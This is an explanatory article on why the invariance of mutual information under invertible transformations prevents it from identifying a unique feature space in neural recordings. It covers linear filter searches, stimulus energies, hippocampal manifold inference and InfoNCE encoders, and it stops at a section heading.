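# Why mutual information cannot single out one true feature space in neural activity

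## Mutual information and why invertible transformations leave it unchanged

In information theory, mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other, measured in bits (or in nats, when the logarithms are natural). It comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 work on communication, and neuroscientists use it to measure how much neural activity reveals about what an animal sees, hears or smells.

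Many of them want to know, more specifically, which properties of the stimulus the neurons respond to. A photograph reaches the eye as millions of points of light, yet a cell in the visual cortex may respond only to the orientation of an edge at one spot. A feature space is a set of variables, such as orientation and contrast, together with the coordinates used to express them.

Comparing how much mutual information different feature spaces share with recorded neural activity cannot identify a single best feature space, because invertible transformations leave mutual information unchanged. If we transform one set of features into another from which we can recover the first exactly, both sets share the same mutual information with the activity, however much the transformation bends or stretches the space. Infinitely many feature spaces therefore tie for the highest mutual information, and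 a researcher needs another assumption to choose among them.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) write in *Category learning in deep neural networks* that when an analyst has only the data, the underlying feature space "cannot be uniquely identified", because any smooth, invertible change of representation gives an equivalent one. Their paper concerns networks that sort inputs into categories, so they consider information about the category, but the same argument applies to information about neural responses. They allow one exception, for an experimenter who builds a series of morphs between two stimuli and therefore knows the feature space of those stimuli.

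### Stimuli, responses and features

Let x be the stimulus and r the response, a list of numbers with one entry per neuron. The response is noisy, so the same stimulus gives a different r on each trial, and each stimulus has a distribution of responses, p(r|x). A feature is a function of the stimulus, z = f(x), and may consist of several numbers. The goal is to find an f that explains r.

The uncertainty about z is its entropy,

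H(z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is largest when z has many equally likely values. The conditional entropy H(z|r) is the uncertainty about z that remains, on average, for someone who knows r. Mutual information is the difference:

I(z;r) = H(z) − H(z|r) = H(r) − H(r|z).

It is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when z and r are independent. For proofs another form is handier. Take the probability of z and r occurring together, divide it by the probability they would have together if they were independent, and average the logarithm:

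I(z;r) = average of log₂ [ p(z,r) / (p(z) p(r)) ].

Recordings from mice give a sense of scale. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, analysed the visual cortex of a mouse that was watching striped patterns, or gratings, at 32 orientations. With 32 equally likely stimuli the entropy is log₂ 32, or 5 bits. On their estimate 63 neurons are enough to halve the uncertainty, and 613 neurons bring the mutual information within 1% of the full 5 bits. (They treat each neuron as simply active or silent, and as independent of the others once the stimulus is given. For gratings that model predicts the measured correlations between neurons well.)

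If the 32 gratings are numbered in random order, each number still identifies exactly one orientation, so the mutual information remains 5 bits. The numbering doesn't preserve which orientations are neighbours or the circle they form. Since the mutual information is the same in both cases, it gives no reason to prefer the angles to the numbers.

One more tool is necessary. The data processing inequality states that processing cannot create information: if w is a function of z, then I(w;r) ≤ I(z;r). The reason is a piece of bookkeeping. The pair (z, w) carries the same information about r as z alone, since w adds nothing for someone who already has z. Counting that total in the other order, w first and then whatever z adds to it, gives

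I(z;r) = I(w;r) + I(z;r|w),

and the last term, the information that z still holds for someone who knows w, cannot be negative.

### Two proofs

Let w = g(z), where g is invertible, meaning that each value of z gives a different value of w and z can be recovered exactly from w.

When z is continuous, g stretches some parts of the space and squeezes others. Where it stretches, the probability density thins out. The factor, J, is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives ∂z/∂w. So p(w) = p(z) J for the feature alone, and p(w,r) = p(z,r) J for the feature and the response together, because r has not changed. In the ratio that defines mutual information, J appears above and below the line:

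p(w,r) / (p(w) p(r)) = p(z,r) J / (p(z) J p(r)) = p(z,r) / (p(z) p(r)).

The transformation therefore leaves the logarithm unchanged for each pair of feature and response, so its average is unchanged too. Teşileanu, Cocco and colleagues (2019) work through this calculation for a model of the sense of smell in *Adaptation of olfactory receptor abundances for efficient coding*. They relabel the odour concentrations and the neural responses at the same time, and the determinant for each cancels separately.

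The other proof needs no derivatives. Since w is a function of z, the data processing inequality gives I(w;r) ≤ I(z;r). Since z is also a function of w, I(z;r) ≤ I(w;r), so the two are equal. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) point out this proof in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*. The proof covers discrete labels, such as the random numbers for the gratings, as easily as smooth curves.

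The two spaces can have different numbers of coordinates. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) proves the result for every continuous map that never sends two points to the same point, including maps into a larger space. For example, rolling a one-dimensional variable into a spiral in the plane gives it two coordinates but loses no information.

### A feature and its cube

Suppose z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single neuron responds with r = z + noise, where the noise is also normal with variance 1. The mutual information between z and r is ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) = ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bit. The correlation ρ between z and r is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the standard formula for two normal variables, −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), also gives 0.5 bit.

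If the stimulus is described by z³ instead of z, the response still shares 0.5 bit with it. Cubing stretches large values and shrinks small ones, but the cube root recovers every original value, taking −8 back to −2 and 8 back to 2. The correlation does fall. The covariance of z³ and r is the average of z⁴, which is 3, and the variance of z³ is the average of z⁶, which is 15, so the correlation is 3/√(15 × 2), or about 0.55. Putting 0.55 into the formula for normal variables would give 0.26 bit, about half the true figure, but the formula does not apply because z³ is not normal and its relation to r is nonlinear.

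Squaring z is not invertible because z and −z have the same square. It reduces the mutual information with r to about 0.2 bit, and no later processing of z² can recover the rest. The correlation between z² and r is exactly zero, even though they share about 0.2 bit of information.

Differential entropy, h, extends entropy to continuous variables by replacing the sum with an integral. Unlike discrete entropy, it can change under an invertible transformation. A transformation g changes h(z) by the average logarithm of the absolute value of its Jacobian determinant, which in one dimension is the average of log₂ |g′(z)| (Huang and Zhang, 2016, *Information-Theoretic Bounds and Approximations in Neural Population Coding*). For example, multiplying z by 10 adds 3.32 bits, and cubing a standard normal z subtracts 0.25 bits. The conditional entropy changes by the same amount, so the mutual information,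 which is the difference between the two entropies, stays the same.

| Feature | Correlation with r | h(feature), bits | h(feature given r), bits | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.71 | 2.05 | 1.55 | 0.50 |
| 10z | 0.71 | 5.37 | 4.87 | 0.50 |
| z³ | 0.55 | 1.80 | 1.30 | 0.50 |

Replacing every value with its percentile shows why these features share the same mutual information with r. A stimulus at the 84th percentile of z is also at the 84th percentile of 10z and of z³, so all three become the same variable. Converting r to percentiles as well leaves the copula, which is the pattern of dependence between two variables after their individual distributions are removed. Foresti and colleagues note that mutual information depends only on the copula.

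### What maximal information fixes

No feature can carry more information about the response than the whole stimulus does, so I(x;r) is the ceiling. The bookkeeping behind the data processing inequality shows what a feature must do to reach it:

I(x;r) = I(z;r) + I(x;r|z).

The last term is zero only when the rest of the stimulus doesn't help predict the response once z is known, that is, when p(r|x) = p(r|z). A feature with this property is called sufficient.

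Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement, because the full stimulus, with every pixel, is sufficient. To get a sufficient feature with nothing superfluous, we can put two stimuli in the same group exactly when they give the same distribution of responses, and use the group label as the feature. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, describe this grouping for any system with an input and an output. It retains all the input's information about the output, has the lowest entropy of all groupings that do so, and is unique, apart from sets of inputs with probability zero.

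Such a feature is minimal sufficient, which means that it can be computed from any other sufficient feature. Continuous features need this definition because "lowest entropy" would depend on the choice of units, as the row for 10z shows. If two features m and m′ are both minimal sufficient, each can be computed from the other, so each is an invertible relabelling of the other. *The Computational Structure of Spike Trains* (2010), which applies the idea to predicting a neuron's future spikes from its past ones, states that the minimal sufficient statistic is unique "up to isomorphism", that is, up to relabelling.

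Suppose that a population of neurons responds to the orientation of a grating but not to its colour. Mutual information then rules out colour as an explanation of the responses, along with any feature that groups left-tilted gratings with right-tilted ones. Gratings that differ only in colour belong in one group, because the responses to them are indistinguishable. However, mutual information does not determine how to represent orientation numerically. It is the same whether each orientation is labelled with its angle in degrees, the cube of that angle or a unique random serial number. It therefore cannot establish whether 10° and 20° are as far apart as 50° and 60° or, when there are several features, which directions in the feature space are its axes.

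Equivalent feature spaces always carry equal information, but two feature spaces can carry equal information without being equivalent. For example, a population could share 0.5 bit with the colour of a light and 0.5 bit with its position, even though colour is not a relabelling of position. Equal information guarantees equivalence only when both feature spaces carry the maximum possible information and both are minimal.

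The same distinction applies to a model's parameters. Suppose the feature is a weighted sum of two stimulus variables, z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. Changing the ratio of the weights changes which stimuli share a value of z, so data can determine the ratio. Doubling both weights only relabels z, so no amount of data will favour one scale over the other. *Learning quantitative sequence-function relationships from massively parallel experiments* (2015), which fits models that predict a measurement from a biological sequence, uses the term "diffeomorphic modes" for such directions in parameter space, along which mutual information stays constant whatever the data.

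### Where the result stops

The theorem compares descriptions of the stimulus by their information about a noisy response. The noise is necessary because a continuous feature z = f(x) carries infinite information about x itself, since an exact real number has infinitely many digits. Without noise, the information would be infinite for every such feature and could not distinguish useful features from useless ones.

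*Renormalized Mutual Information for Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2020) offers a repair. Imagine a little noise of size ε on the input. The feature inherits noise of size ε times the slope of f, and the information becomes finite, though it grows without limit as ε shrinks. The part that grows is the same for all features with the same number of dimensions, so one can subtract it. For a one-dimensional feature this leaves

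h(z) − average of log |∇f(x)|,

the entropy of the feature minus a correction for how steeply it varies with the input. A relabelling of z changes both terms by the same amount, and the invariance returns. Without the correction, a search for the feature with the highest entropy would do no more than reward large units.

The invariance in this construction depends on the noise entering before the feature. Noise that enters after a relabelling breaks it. For example, the response z + noise shares 0.5 bit with z, while 10z + noise, with the same noise, shares ½ log₂ 101, or 3.3 bits. In real neurons, noise is also added after the signal is set by the tuning curve, which is the neuron's average response as a function of the stimulus. Swapping one tuning curve for another is therefore not a relabelling and can change the information.

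*Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) gives an example in which the average responses to a range of stimuli form a straight line in a space with one axis per neuron. If the line is folded over on itself, neighbouring stimuli remain as easy to distinguish as before, but stimuli on opposite sides of the fold now evoke similar responses, so the mutual information falls. The theorem applies to different descriptions of one set of recordings, not to how other neurons would have responded.

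Estimates of mutual information from finite data can change under an invertible transformation, even though the true value does not. Czyż and colleagues twisted two-dimensional normal data into tighter and tighter spirals. The true mutual information stayed the same, but their estimates from 10,000 samples generally got worse.

### From permutations to all invertible maps

Since maximal information leaves a whole class of feature spaces standing, the thing to ask of any further assumption is how much smaller it makes the class. The technical term is identifiability. A latent variable is one that nobody records and that a researcher infers in order to explain the recordings. Data and stated assumptions identify a model's latent variables either fully or "up to" some class of transformations, and that class is the remaining ambiguity. The usual classes, from the narrowest to the widest, are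 these:

| Remaining ambiguity | What is still settled | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | Each variable and its values | Which variable comes first |
| Rotations and reflections | Distances and angles | The direction of the axes |
| Invertible linear maps | Which points lie on a straight line | Distances, angles, axes |
| All invertible maps | Which stimuli share a label | Coordinates, distances, axes |

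Each class contains the one above it. In ten dimensions there are about 3.6 million permutations, which leave only the order of the variables uncertain. Rotations in ten dimensions form a continuous family with 45 free parameters, and linear maps form one with 100. No finite number of parameters can describe all invertible maps, and if discontinuous maps are allowed, even the number of dimensions is undetermined.

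One common class, permutations combined with a separate invertible relabelling of each axis, does not fit on this ladder. It keeps the variables separate but allows any invertible stretching of each one, so it is wider than the permutations but neither wider nor narrower than the rotations. Czyż and colleagues cite work that identifies the hidden causes of data up to rotations and reflections, work that identifies them up to permutations and axis-by-axis relabelling, and work that identifies them only up to smooth invertible maps.

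A researcher can also narrow the class, perhaps without noticing, by choosing a measure that is invariant under fewer transformations. *Invariance before structure* (2026) computes a Gaussian mutual information between the variables a network has learned and the true ones, which is invariant under invertible linear maps. This measure amounts to the 0.26-bit calculation above, giving 0.5 bit for z and 10z but 0.26 bit for z³. So z seems to be a better feature than z³, but that preference for linear relations comes from the measure rather than the neuron.

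### Three meanings of "true"

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what "the true feature space" means. It could mean the variables that generated the data, such as the angle at which an experimenter set a grating. It could also mean the variables that later brain areas use, or a space in which each coordinate belongs to one neuron. These can differ. An experimenter sets the angle in degrees, but a brain need not compute in degrees or assign one neuron to each variable.

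In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence for claims that a neural response r represents a feature s under four relations. Sensitivity is I(s;r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about s that the response removes. Specificity is I(s;r)/H(r), the share of the response's variability that s accounts for. Invariance is 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s), where n stands for other features, and it equals 1 when they explain nothing more about the response once s is given. Functionality means that later processes in the brain use the information. It has no such formula because whether they use it is a causal question.

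Sensitivity, specificity and invariance are all calculated from entropies and mutual informations. For discrete variables, an invertible relabelling of the feature s changes none of these quantities. If a neural population scores perfectly on all three measures for orientation in degrees, it also scores perfectly when each orientation is replaced by its own random serial number.

The ratios become unreliable with continuous variables. *NMINE* (2026) shows that dividing by a differential entropy breaks the invariance even under a change of scale. In the example of the cube, sensitivity would be 0.24 for z and 0.28 for z³. For z/10, whose differential entropy is negative, it would be −0.39, which is meaningless. Pohl and colleagues, who define their measures for discrete variables, acknowledge that normalising continuous ones is particularly challenging.

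These measures can separate features that are not relabellings of each other. Pohl and colleagues use the example of an apple's ripeness. If the red apples in an experiment tend to be ripe and the green ones unripe, a response that follows colour will look sensitive to ripeness, and adding ripe green apples exposes the mistake. But the test works only because someone has already decided what counts as s and what counts as n. If we replace ripeness and colour with two mixtures of them, such as their sum and their difference, the pair carries the same information as before, but we get a different answer when we ask what the response is invariant to.

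Functionality concerns the variables that later brain areas use, and the strongest evidence for it comes from intervention. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment by Salzman and co-workers, who stimulated neurons with a particular preferred direction of motion in monkeys' middle temporal area. The monkeys' reports of the motion they saw shifted towards that direction. This is good evidence that the animals use these neurons to judge motion, but it does not determine which coordinates the brain uses, because a shift in direction is also a shift in any one-to-one code for direction.

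The choice of coordinates starts to matter once we assume limits on the decoder. Many researchers use only linear decoders, on the view that a single downstream neuron can do little more than take a weighted sum of its inputs. For such a decoder, z and z³ are no longer equivalent, because the best linear prediction from r recovers 50% of the variance of z but only 30% of the variance of z³. Limits on the decoder also help explain why the visual system has later stages. By the data processing inequality, these stages cannot hold more information about an object's category than the early stages do, and a sophisticated model can decode the category from early visual areas. But responses in the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage, are much more specific to category and depend much less on the object's orientation. The later stages change the information's format, which mutual information does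 not measure.

Mutual information gives no reason to prefer the axes of single neurons either, because the theorem applies to r as well as to z. Teşileanu and colleagues give an example from smell. In mammals, the neurons that carry one type of smell receptor send their fibres to between 2 and 16 glomeruli, which are small relay structures in the olfactory bulb. If we replace the responses of two glomeruli that serve the same receptor type with their sum and a suitably weighted difference, then in the model the difference is pure noise and the sum carries all the pair's information about the odour. The information is therefore the same whether the receptor type has one glomerulus or two. An argument that single cells are the natural coordinates of neural activity has to rest on something else, such as the wiring or the limits of whatever reads the cells.

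## A visual neuron's preferred stimulus features: restricting the search to linear projections

Allowing only certain functions of the stimulus as candidates can narrow the class of equivalent feature spaces. For neurons in the visual system, a common choice is the linear projection, which multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Neuroscientists call the list of weights a filter and often draw it as a picture, light where the weights are positive and dark where they are negative.

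Sharpee, Rust and Bialek (2004), in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, introduced a search for the most informative filters, which they named maximally informative dimensions. They assume that the probability of a spike depends on the stimulus s only through K projections,

P(spike|s) = P(spike) f(s₁, …, s_K), where s_i = e_i · s,

and that K is much smaller than the number of stimulus dimensions D, typically 100 to 1,000. The function f can have any shape. The assumption therefore limits which variables affect the neuron but not how the neuron combines them.

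### The information in one spike

A spike is informative to the extent that the stimuli that precede spikes differ from stimuli in general. Averaged over spikes, the information is

I_spike = ∫ P(s|spike) log₂ [ P(s|spike) / P(s) ] ds.

No experiment is long enough to fill a histogram with hundreds of dimensions. But if the experimenter shows the same film many times, the firing rate r(t) at each moment, compared with the average rate r̄, gives the same quantity:

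I_spike = time average of (r(t)/r̄) log₂ (r(t)/r̄).

This is the ceiling for any feature. The projection x = v · s on a trial vector v is a single number, so its information requires only two ordinary histograms, one of x for all stimuli and one for the stimuli that precede a spike:

I(v) = ∫ P_v(x|spike) log₂ [ P_v(x|spike) / P_v(x) ] dx.

I(v) reaches the ceiling when the neuron depends on only one filter and v points along it. Applying an invertible function to x leaves I(v) unchanged, for the same reason that it leaves mutual information unchanged.

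I(v) omits the information carried by time bins without spikes, so it is not quite the mutual information between projection and response. Williamson, Sahani and Pillow (2015), in *The Equivalence of Information-Theoretic and Likelihood-Based Methods for Neural Dimensionality Reduction*, prove that maximising I(v) is equivalent to fitting a Poisson model, in which each spike is independent of the others once the rate is known. If every time bin holds at most one spike and a fifth of the bins hold one, the method ignores at least 10% of the information. They also simulate a neuron that fires exactly once in response to some stimuli, and either twice or not at all, with equal probability, in response to others. Its average rate never changes, so I(v) is zero in every direction and the search finds nothing, even though the spike count depends on the stimulus. The neuron is contrived, but it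 shows that the "most informative" filter depends on which aspect of the response the analyst measures.

### Climbing the gradient

The search runs as follows.

1. Take one of the stimuli at random as the first guess for v.
2. Project every stimulus on v, build the two histograms and compute I(v).
3. Compute the gradient, the direction in which I(v) rises fastest.
4. Move v along that direction to the best point found. Occasionally accept a worse point, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, so that v can escape from a minor peak.
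5. When I(v) stops rising, compare it with I_spike. If the gap is larger than sampling error can explain, add another vector and maximise the information that the vectors carry jointly.

The gradient is

∇I = ∫ P_v(x) [ ⟨s|x, spike⟩ − ⟨s|x⟩ ] (d/dx) [ P_v(x|spike) / P_v(x) ] dx.

Here ⟨s|x⟩ is the average of all stimuli whose projection is x, and ⟨s|x, spike⟩ is the average of those that precede a spike. If v is the neuron's only filter, all stimuli with the same x are equally likely to cause a spike, so the two averages are equal and the gradient is zero. If v is wrong, the difference between the averages shows what to add to it. Once the search has found v, the ratio of the two histograms gives the shape of f.

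### Why the average stimulus before a spike misleads

An older and much simpler method is to average the stimuli that precede spikes. If the pixels are independent normal variables, this spike-triggered average is proportional to the filter. If they are normal but correlated, the average is a blurred version of the filter, and the inverse of the stimulus covariance matrix C removes the blur. This works because of an identity for normal variables with mean zero. For any firing rate r(s),

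average of s_i r = Σ_j C_ij × (average of ∂r/∂s_j).

When r depends on the stimulus only through e · s, each derivative on the right is proportional to the matching weight in e. The spike-triggered average is then Ce times a constant, and multiplying it by C⁻¹ recovers e up to that constant.

Photographs are far from normally distributed, so the identity has extra terms that C⁻¹ doesn't remove. Those terms vanish if the firing rate is a linear function of the stimulus, but a firing threshold makes the rate nonlinear.

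Sharpee and colleagues measured the error by simulating a simple cell, a cell in the primary visual cortex (V1) that responds to an edge at a particular position. The model cell fired when the projection of a 30 × 30 patch of a photograph onto its filter, plus noise, crossed a threshold. They scored each estimate by its dot product with the true filter, both scaled to length 1, so that a perfect match scores 1. After the correction by C⁻¹, the spike-triggered average scored about 0.14, even though they had calculated it exactly, as if from unlimited data. The estimate found by maximising information scored 0.92 with about 50,000 spikes. When they replaced the photographs with normally distributed stimuli that had the same covariance, the correction recovered the filter. So the failure comes from the higher-order structure of photographs, not from correlations between pairs of pixels.

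They also played English and Russian prose to a model auditory neuron. The two languages gave different spike-triggered averages, but their most informative filters were almost the same, and both matched the model neuron's actual filter.

Information is still an imprecise measure of how close a search is to the true filter. In the simple-cell simulation, I(v) stayed almost constant while the match to the true filter continued to improve. Natural images are so strongly correlated that even a random vector can capture a good part of the information. In practice, researchers therefore have to deal with candidates whose information is nearly equal, as well as those whose information is exactly equal.

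### What the linear restriction settles

For a neuron with one relevant filter, doubling every weight or reversing every sign only relabels the values of x. No other change to the filter gives exactly the same mutual information, provided the stimuli vary in all directions. If w · s is a function of v · s, then w · s must be constant wherever v · s is constant, which happens only when w is a multiple of v. Restricting the search to linear projections therefore reduces the ambiguity from all invertible maps to multiplication by a nonzero constant.

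The search considered only linear projections of the stimulus, so if x is such a projection, x³ was excluded in advance. A model in which the spike probability is f(x) predicts exactly the same spikes as one that computes u = x³ and then applies f(∛u), so the recordings cannot distinguish between the two models. The linear restriction is a convention that puts all the nonlinearity into f.

With several filters, the data determine only the subspace they span, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Rowekamp and Sharpee (2011) note in *Analyzing multicomponent receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* that any non-degenerate linear combination of the filters gives an equivalent description. The filters are therefore determined only up to an invertible linear map. Two filters for a 900-pixel image have 1,800 weights. Specifying the plane they span takes 1,796 numbers, and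 the other four choose a basis within it, which no amount of information about the spikes can determine.

A row of four pixels is enough to show the tie. The first pair of filters is a₁ and a₂, with projections x₁ and x₂. The second pair is b₁ = a₁ + a₂ and b₂ = a₂ − a₁, with projections y₁ and y₂. In this example, the neuron fires whenever x₁² + x₂² exceeds a threshold c, which happens for one stimulus in ten.

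| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | a₁ = (1, 0, −1, 0); a₂ = (0, 1, 0, −1) | b₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1); b₂ = (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Appearance | Two comparisons between pixels two places apart | An edge, bright on the left; a bright bar in the middle |
| Projections of the image (3, 1, 1, 2) | 2 and −1 | 1 and −3 |
| Firing rule | x₁² + x₂² > c | y₁² + y₂² > 2c |
| Information per spike | log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits | log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits |

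Each pair of projections can be computed from the other, since x₁ = (y₁ − y₂)/2 and x₂ = (y₁ + y₂)/2. A researcher whose search ended at y₁ and y₂ could report that the neuron combines an edge detector with a bar detector, while one whose search ended at x₁ and x₂ would see neither. The two models would predict identical spikes.

Choosing the pair with the simpler firing rule can break the tie in some cases, but it adds the assumption that simpler rules are preferable. If the neuron fires when |x₁| > c or |x₂| > c, the same rule for the second pair is |y₁ − y₂| > 2c or |y₁ + y₂| > 2c, which is more complicated. Simplicity doesn't help with the sum of squares, which has the same form for both pairs.

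Sharpee and colleagues used an either-or rule of this kind to simulate a complex cell, a V1 cell that responds to an edge of the right orientation over a range of positions. The best single vector captured about 60% of the information per spike, and the best two captured about 90%. The two vectors were rotated relative to the model's filters and were not at right angles to each other, but the plane they spanned was close to the plane of the filters, with an overlap of 0.82, where 1 means identical.

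Rowekamp and Sharpee found that trying to single out a basis by rank, taking the most informative filter first and then the most informative one at right angles to it, can also miss the subspace itself when the stimuli are natural images. For a model cell with two filters, this one-by-one search reached an overlap of 0.60 and a joint search 0.875. With random noise, the two did about equally well. In natural images, directions inside the relevant plane are correlated with directions outside it, so the single most informative vector may not lie in the plane. In recordings from 47 V1 cells, three filters found jointly explained significantly more information than three found one at a time. For one simple cell, the first filter explained 30% of the information, the first two 55% and all three 73%.

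### Stimulus energies

A complex cell seems to respond to one thing, an edge of a certain orientation, yet the linear method needs two filters to describe it. Rajan and Bialek (2012), in *Maximally informative "stimulus energies" in the analysis of neural responses*, replace the vector with a symmetric matrix Q and look for a single quadratic feature, which they call a stimulus energy:

x = sᵀQs = Σ s_i Q_ij s_j.

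The search climbs the same kind of gradient, with averages of the products s_i s_j in place of averages of s. But for 900 pixels, Q has 405,450 independent entries, while a filter has only 900 weights. Limiting the rank of Q reduces this number by building Q from p vectors, so that x = (v₁ · s)² + … + (v_p · s)².

They tested this on a model complex cell with two striped filters a quarter of a cycle apart, using 20,000 patches of natural images. The search recovered the pair up to a rotation, which is less ambiguity than the linear method leaves, because it assumes a quadratic feature. In the four-pixel example, a₁ and a₁ + a₂ span the right plane, so they tie with the original pair when f can take any shape. But the sum of their squared projections is x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)², which is a different feature. Apart from overall scaling, only rotations and reflections preserve the sum of squares.

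Rajan and Bialek then fitted matrices of rank 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the same cell. The information reached its maximum at rank 2, the true value, and stayed flat at higher ranks. The extra vectors settled in the plane of the two true filters, as redundant combinations of them, instead of shrinking to zero. For example, three vectors in that plane, 120° apart and each √(2/3) as long as the original filters, give the same sum of squares as the original two. The number of relevant dimensions is therefore the rank at which information stops rising, and counting the filters the search returns would overestimate it.

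In *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) use neural networks to turn this test into a general method. They look for the narrowest bottleneck that still preserves the mutual information between two sets of data, and they find that a standard type of network estimator makes the dimensionality look too high.

The quadratic form is most useful when a linear description would need many filters. Some auditory neurons respond to the power in a frequency band, regardless of the sound wave's phase. If such a neuron smooths the power over a long enough time, each small time shift of its filter counts as another linear dimension. Rajan and Bialek simulated such a neuron responding to about 42 minutes of zebra finch song. They recovered its 300 × 300 matrix from roughly 50,000 spikes, with an error below 5% of the maximum error for two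 unrelated random matrices.

### Projecting the activity instead of the stimulus

The same idea also works in reverse, when the experimenter knows the variable of interest and wants to find where in the neural activity it is carried. In *Manifold Inference by Maximising Information*, Kareithi, Go and colleagues (2025) recorded from area CA1 of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, while mice ran round a circular track. They searched for the linear projection of the population's activity that was most informative about the animal's angular position. They fitted the projection to 75% of the data and tested it on the rest.

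In four of the eight mice, a subspace of two or three dimensions held most of the information about position, and activity in that subspace formed a ring that mapped continuously onto the track. In the other four, a linear decoder could not predict position well even from the whole population. Kareithi and colleagues interpret this as the absence of a population code, but a nonlinear code could also produce poor linear decoding, so the result does not establish that the code was absent.

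Position on the circular track is a single angle, but a ring can't be flattened onto a line without folding, so a linear projection needs at least two coordinates to represent it. Any invertible linear map of those coordinates would carry the same mutual information. Such a map can stretch a circle into a long ellipse, so the mutual information is evidence for the ring and the order of positions along it, but not for their spacing.

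Strictly, the method maximises quadratic mutual information, a related measure that is also zero only when two variables are independent, but is easier to estimate and differentiate. It compares squared probability densities and in general changes under a nonlinear relabelling, so it can rank one projection above others that tie on Shannon's measure. Kareithi (2024), in *Mutual information manifold inference for studying neural population dynamics*, tested an earlier version of the method on synthetic place cells and CA1 recordings. That version's objective also increases with the entropy of the projected variables. Because the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its coordinates, this term can also favour one description over an equally informative one.

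### When the true feature is a curved function of the stimulus

Some curved features cause no difficulty because, on the stimuli in the experiment, each value of the feature corresponds to exactly one value of a linear projection. Williamson and colleagues simulate a neuron whose stimuli all lie on the right half of a circle and whose spike probability rises steadily with the angle, from the bottom of the half-circle to the top. The angle is not a linear function of the two stimulus coordinates, but every angle on the half-circle has its own height, so the vertical projection carries all the information about the angle. Mutual information therefore cannot be used to tell whether the neuron responds to the angle or to the height. On the full circle, two angles share each height, so the vertical projection alone would not be enough.

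In other cases the linear method describes one curved feature with several straight ones. Williamson and colleagues cite evidence that some V1 neurons are sensitive to as many as 15 dimensions, far more than the original search can handle. With 11 bins per filter, a histogram over three filters has 1,331 bins, and one over 15 would have about four quadrillion. They replaced the histogram with a sum of smooth functions, each depending on a single filter, and fitted eight filters to each of 16 V1 cells. *Second Order Dimensionality Reduction Using Minimum and Maximum Mutual Information Models* (Fitzgerald, Rowekamp and colleagues, 2011) instead reaches larger subspaces with models based on second-order statistics.

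Such methods count linear dimensions, and a large count does not show that the neuron has many separate features, because a single stimulus energy can need dozens of filters. *A Nonlinear Information-Theoretic Approach Reveals the Low Dimensionality of Visual Neural Codes* also notes that arguments for high-dimensional population codes often rest on linear measures, and uses mutual information estimates to argue that visual codes have few dimensions. Nonlinear encoders can find curved features directly, but they bring back the larger class of ties that the linear restriction removed.

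The number of relevant dimensions also depends on how the experimenter represents the stimulus. Suppose a neuron responds to the ratio of the brightness of two pixels. In units of brightness, no single weighted sum captures the ratio, so the neuron has two relevant dimensions. If the experimenter takes the logarithm of each pixel first, the ratio becomes a difference, and the same neuron has one relevant dimension. The logarithm is invertible, so the full image carries the same information about the spikes either way. Sharpee and colleagues used photographs without correcting for the way the camera converts light into pixel values, so their filters are linear in the camera's units. The experimenter has to decide before the search begins whether those units, the brightness or its logarithm are the right ones for a given neuron.

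## Encoders for handwritten digits: equal information, unequal usefulness

Neural networks are not restricted to linear maps, so all invertible maps again score equally if mutual information is the only training criterion. Yet machine-learning researchers have trained encoders (functions, usually neural networks, that map data to a feature space) on objectives derived from mutual information, and the resulting features have been useful for recognising objects. Something other than mutual information must have selected these features, and experiments on handwritten digits help to identify it.

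### From infomax to pairs of views

In 1988 Ralph Linsker proposed the infomax principle, which is to choose the encoder g that maximises I(x; g(x)), the information between an input and its representation, possibly under constraints on g. For a continuous input without noise, this quantity can be infinite. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski avoided the problem in 1995 by maximising the entropy of the representation instead, with each output squashed into a fixed range. Unlike mutual information, entropy changes under a relabelling, so their objective can rank invertible maps, but the ranking depends on the squashing function.

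The modern form compares two views of the same image, such as its top and bottom halves. An encoder processes each view, and training maximises the mutual information between the two representations, I(g₁(x₁); g₂(x₂)). *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) traces this set-up back to at least 1992. By the data processing inequality, the two representations cannot share more information than they jointly hold about the whole image, so the new objective is a lower bound on an infomax objective. It is also more practical, because the representations usually have far fewer dimensions than the image and the researcher can choose views that share whatever the encoder should learn.

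Training requires an estimate of the information, and a common one is InfoNCE. Take a batch of K images, and let uᵢ and vᵢ be the representations of the two halves of image i. A function f, called the critic, scores how well a top half and a bottom half go together. The estimate compares the score of each true pair with the scores of the mismatched pairs in the batch:

I_NCE = average of (1/K) Σᵢ ln [ e^f(uᵢ,vᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(uᵢ,vⱼ) ) ].

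With a batch of K = 128, a critic that gives every pair the same score yields an estimate of zero. If it scores true pairs 5 and all others 0, the estimate is 4.23 nats, and if it scores true pairs 10, the estimate is 4.846. The estimate can never exceed ln K, which is 4.852 nats or exactly 7 bits, because the sum in the denominator includes the true pair's term. Picking the correct bottom half out of 128 takes only 7 bits of information, so an encoder can come close to this limit while discarding much of what the two halves share.

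The best possible critic is the logarithm of p(u,v)/(p(u)p(v)), the ratio that defines mutual information, plus any function of u alone. If the critic could be any function, InfoNCE would therefore have the same ties as mutual information. In practice researchers restrict the critic, often to the bilinear form uᵀWv, a weighted sum of products of the two representations' coordinates.

### Invertible encoders, better and worse than pixels

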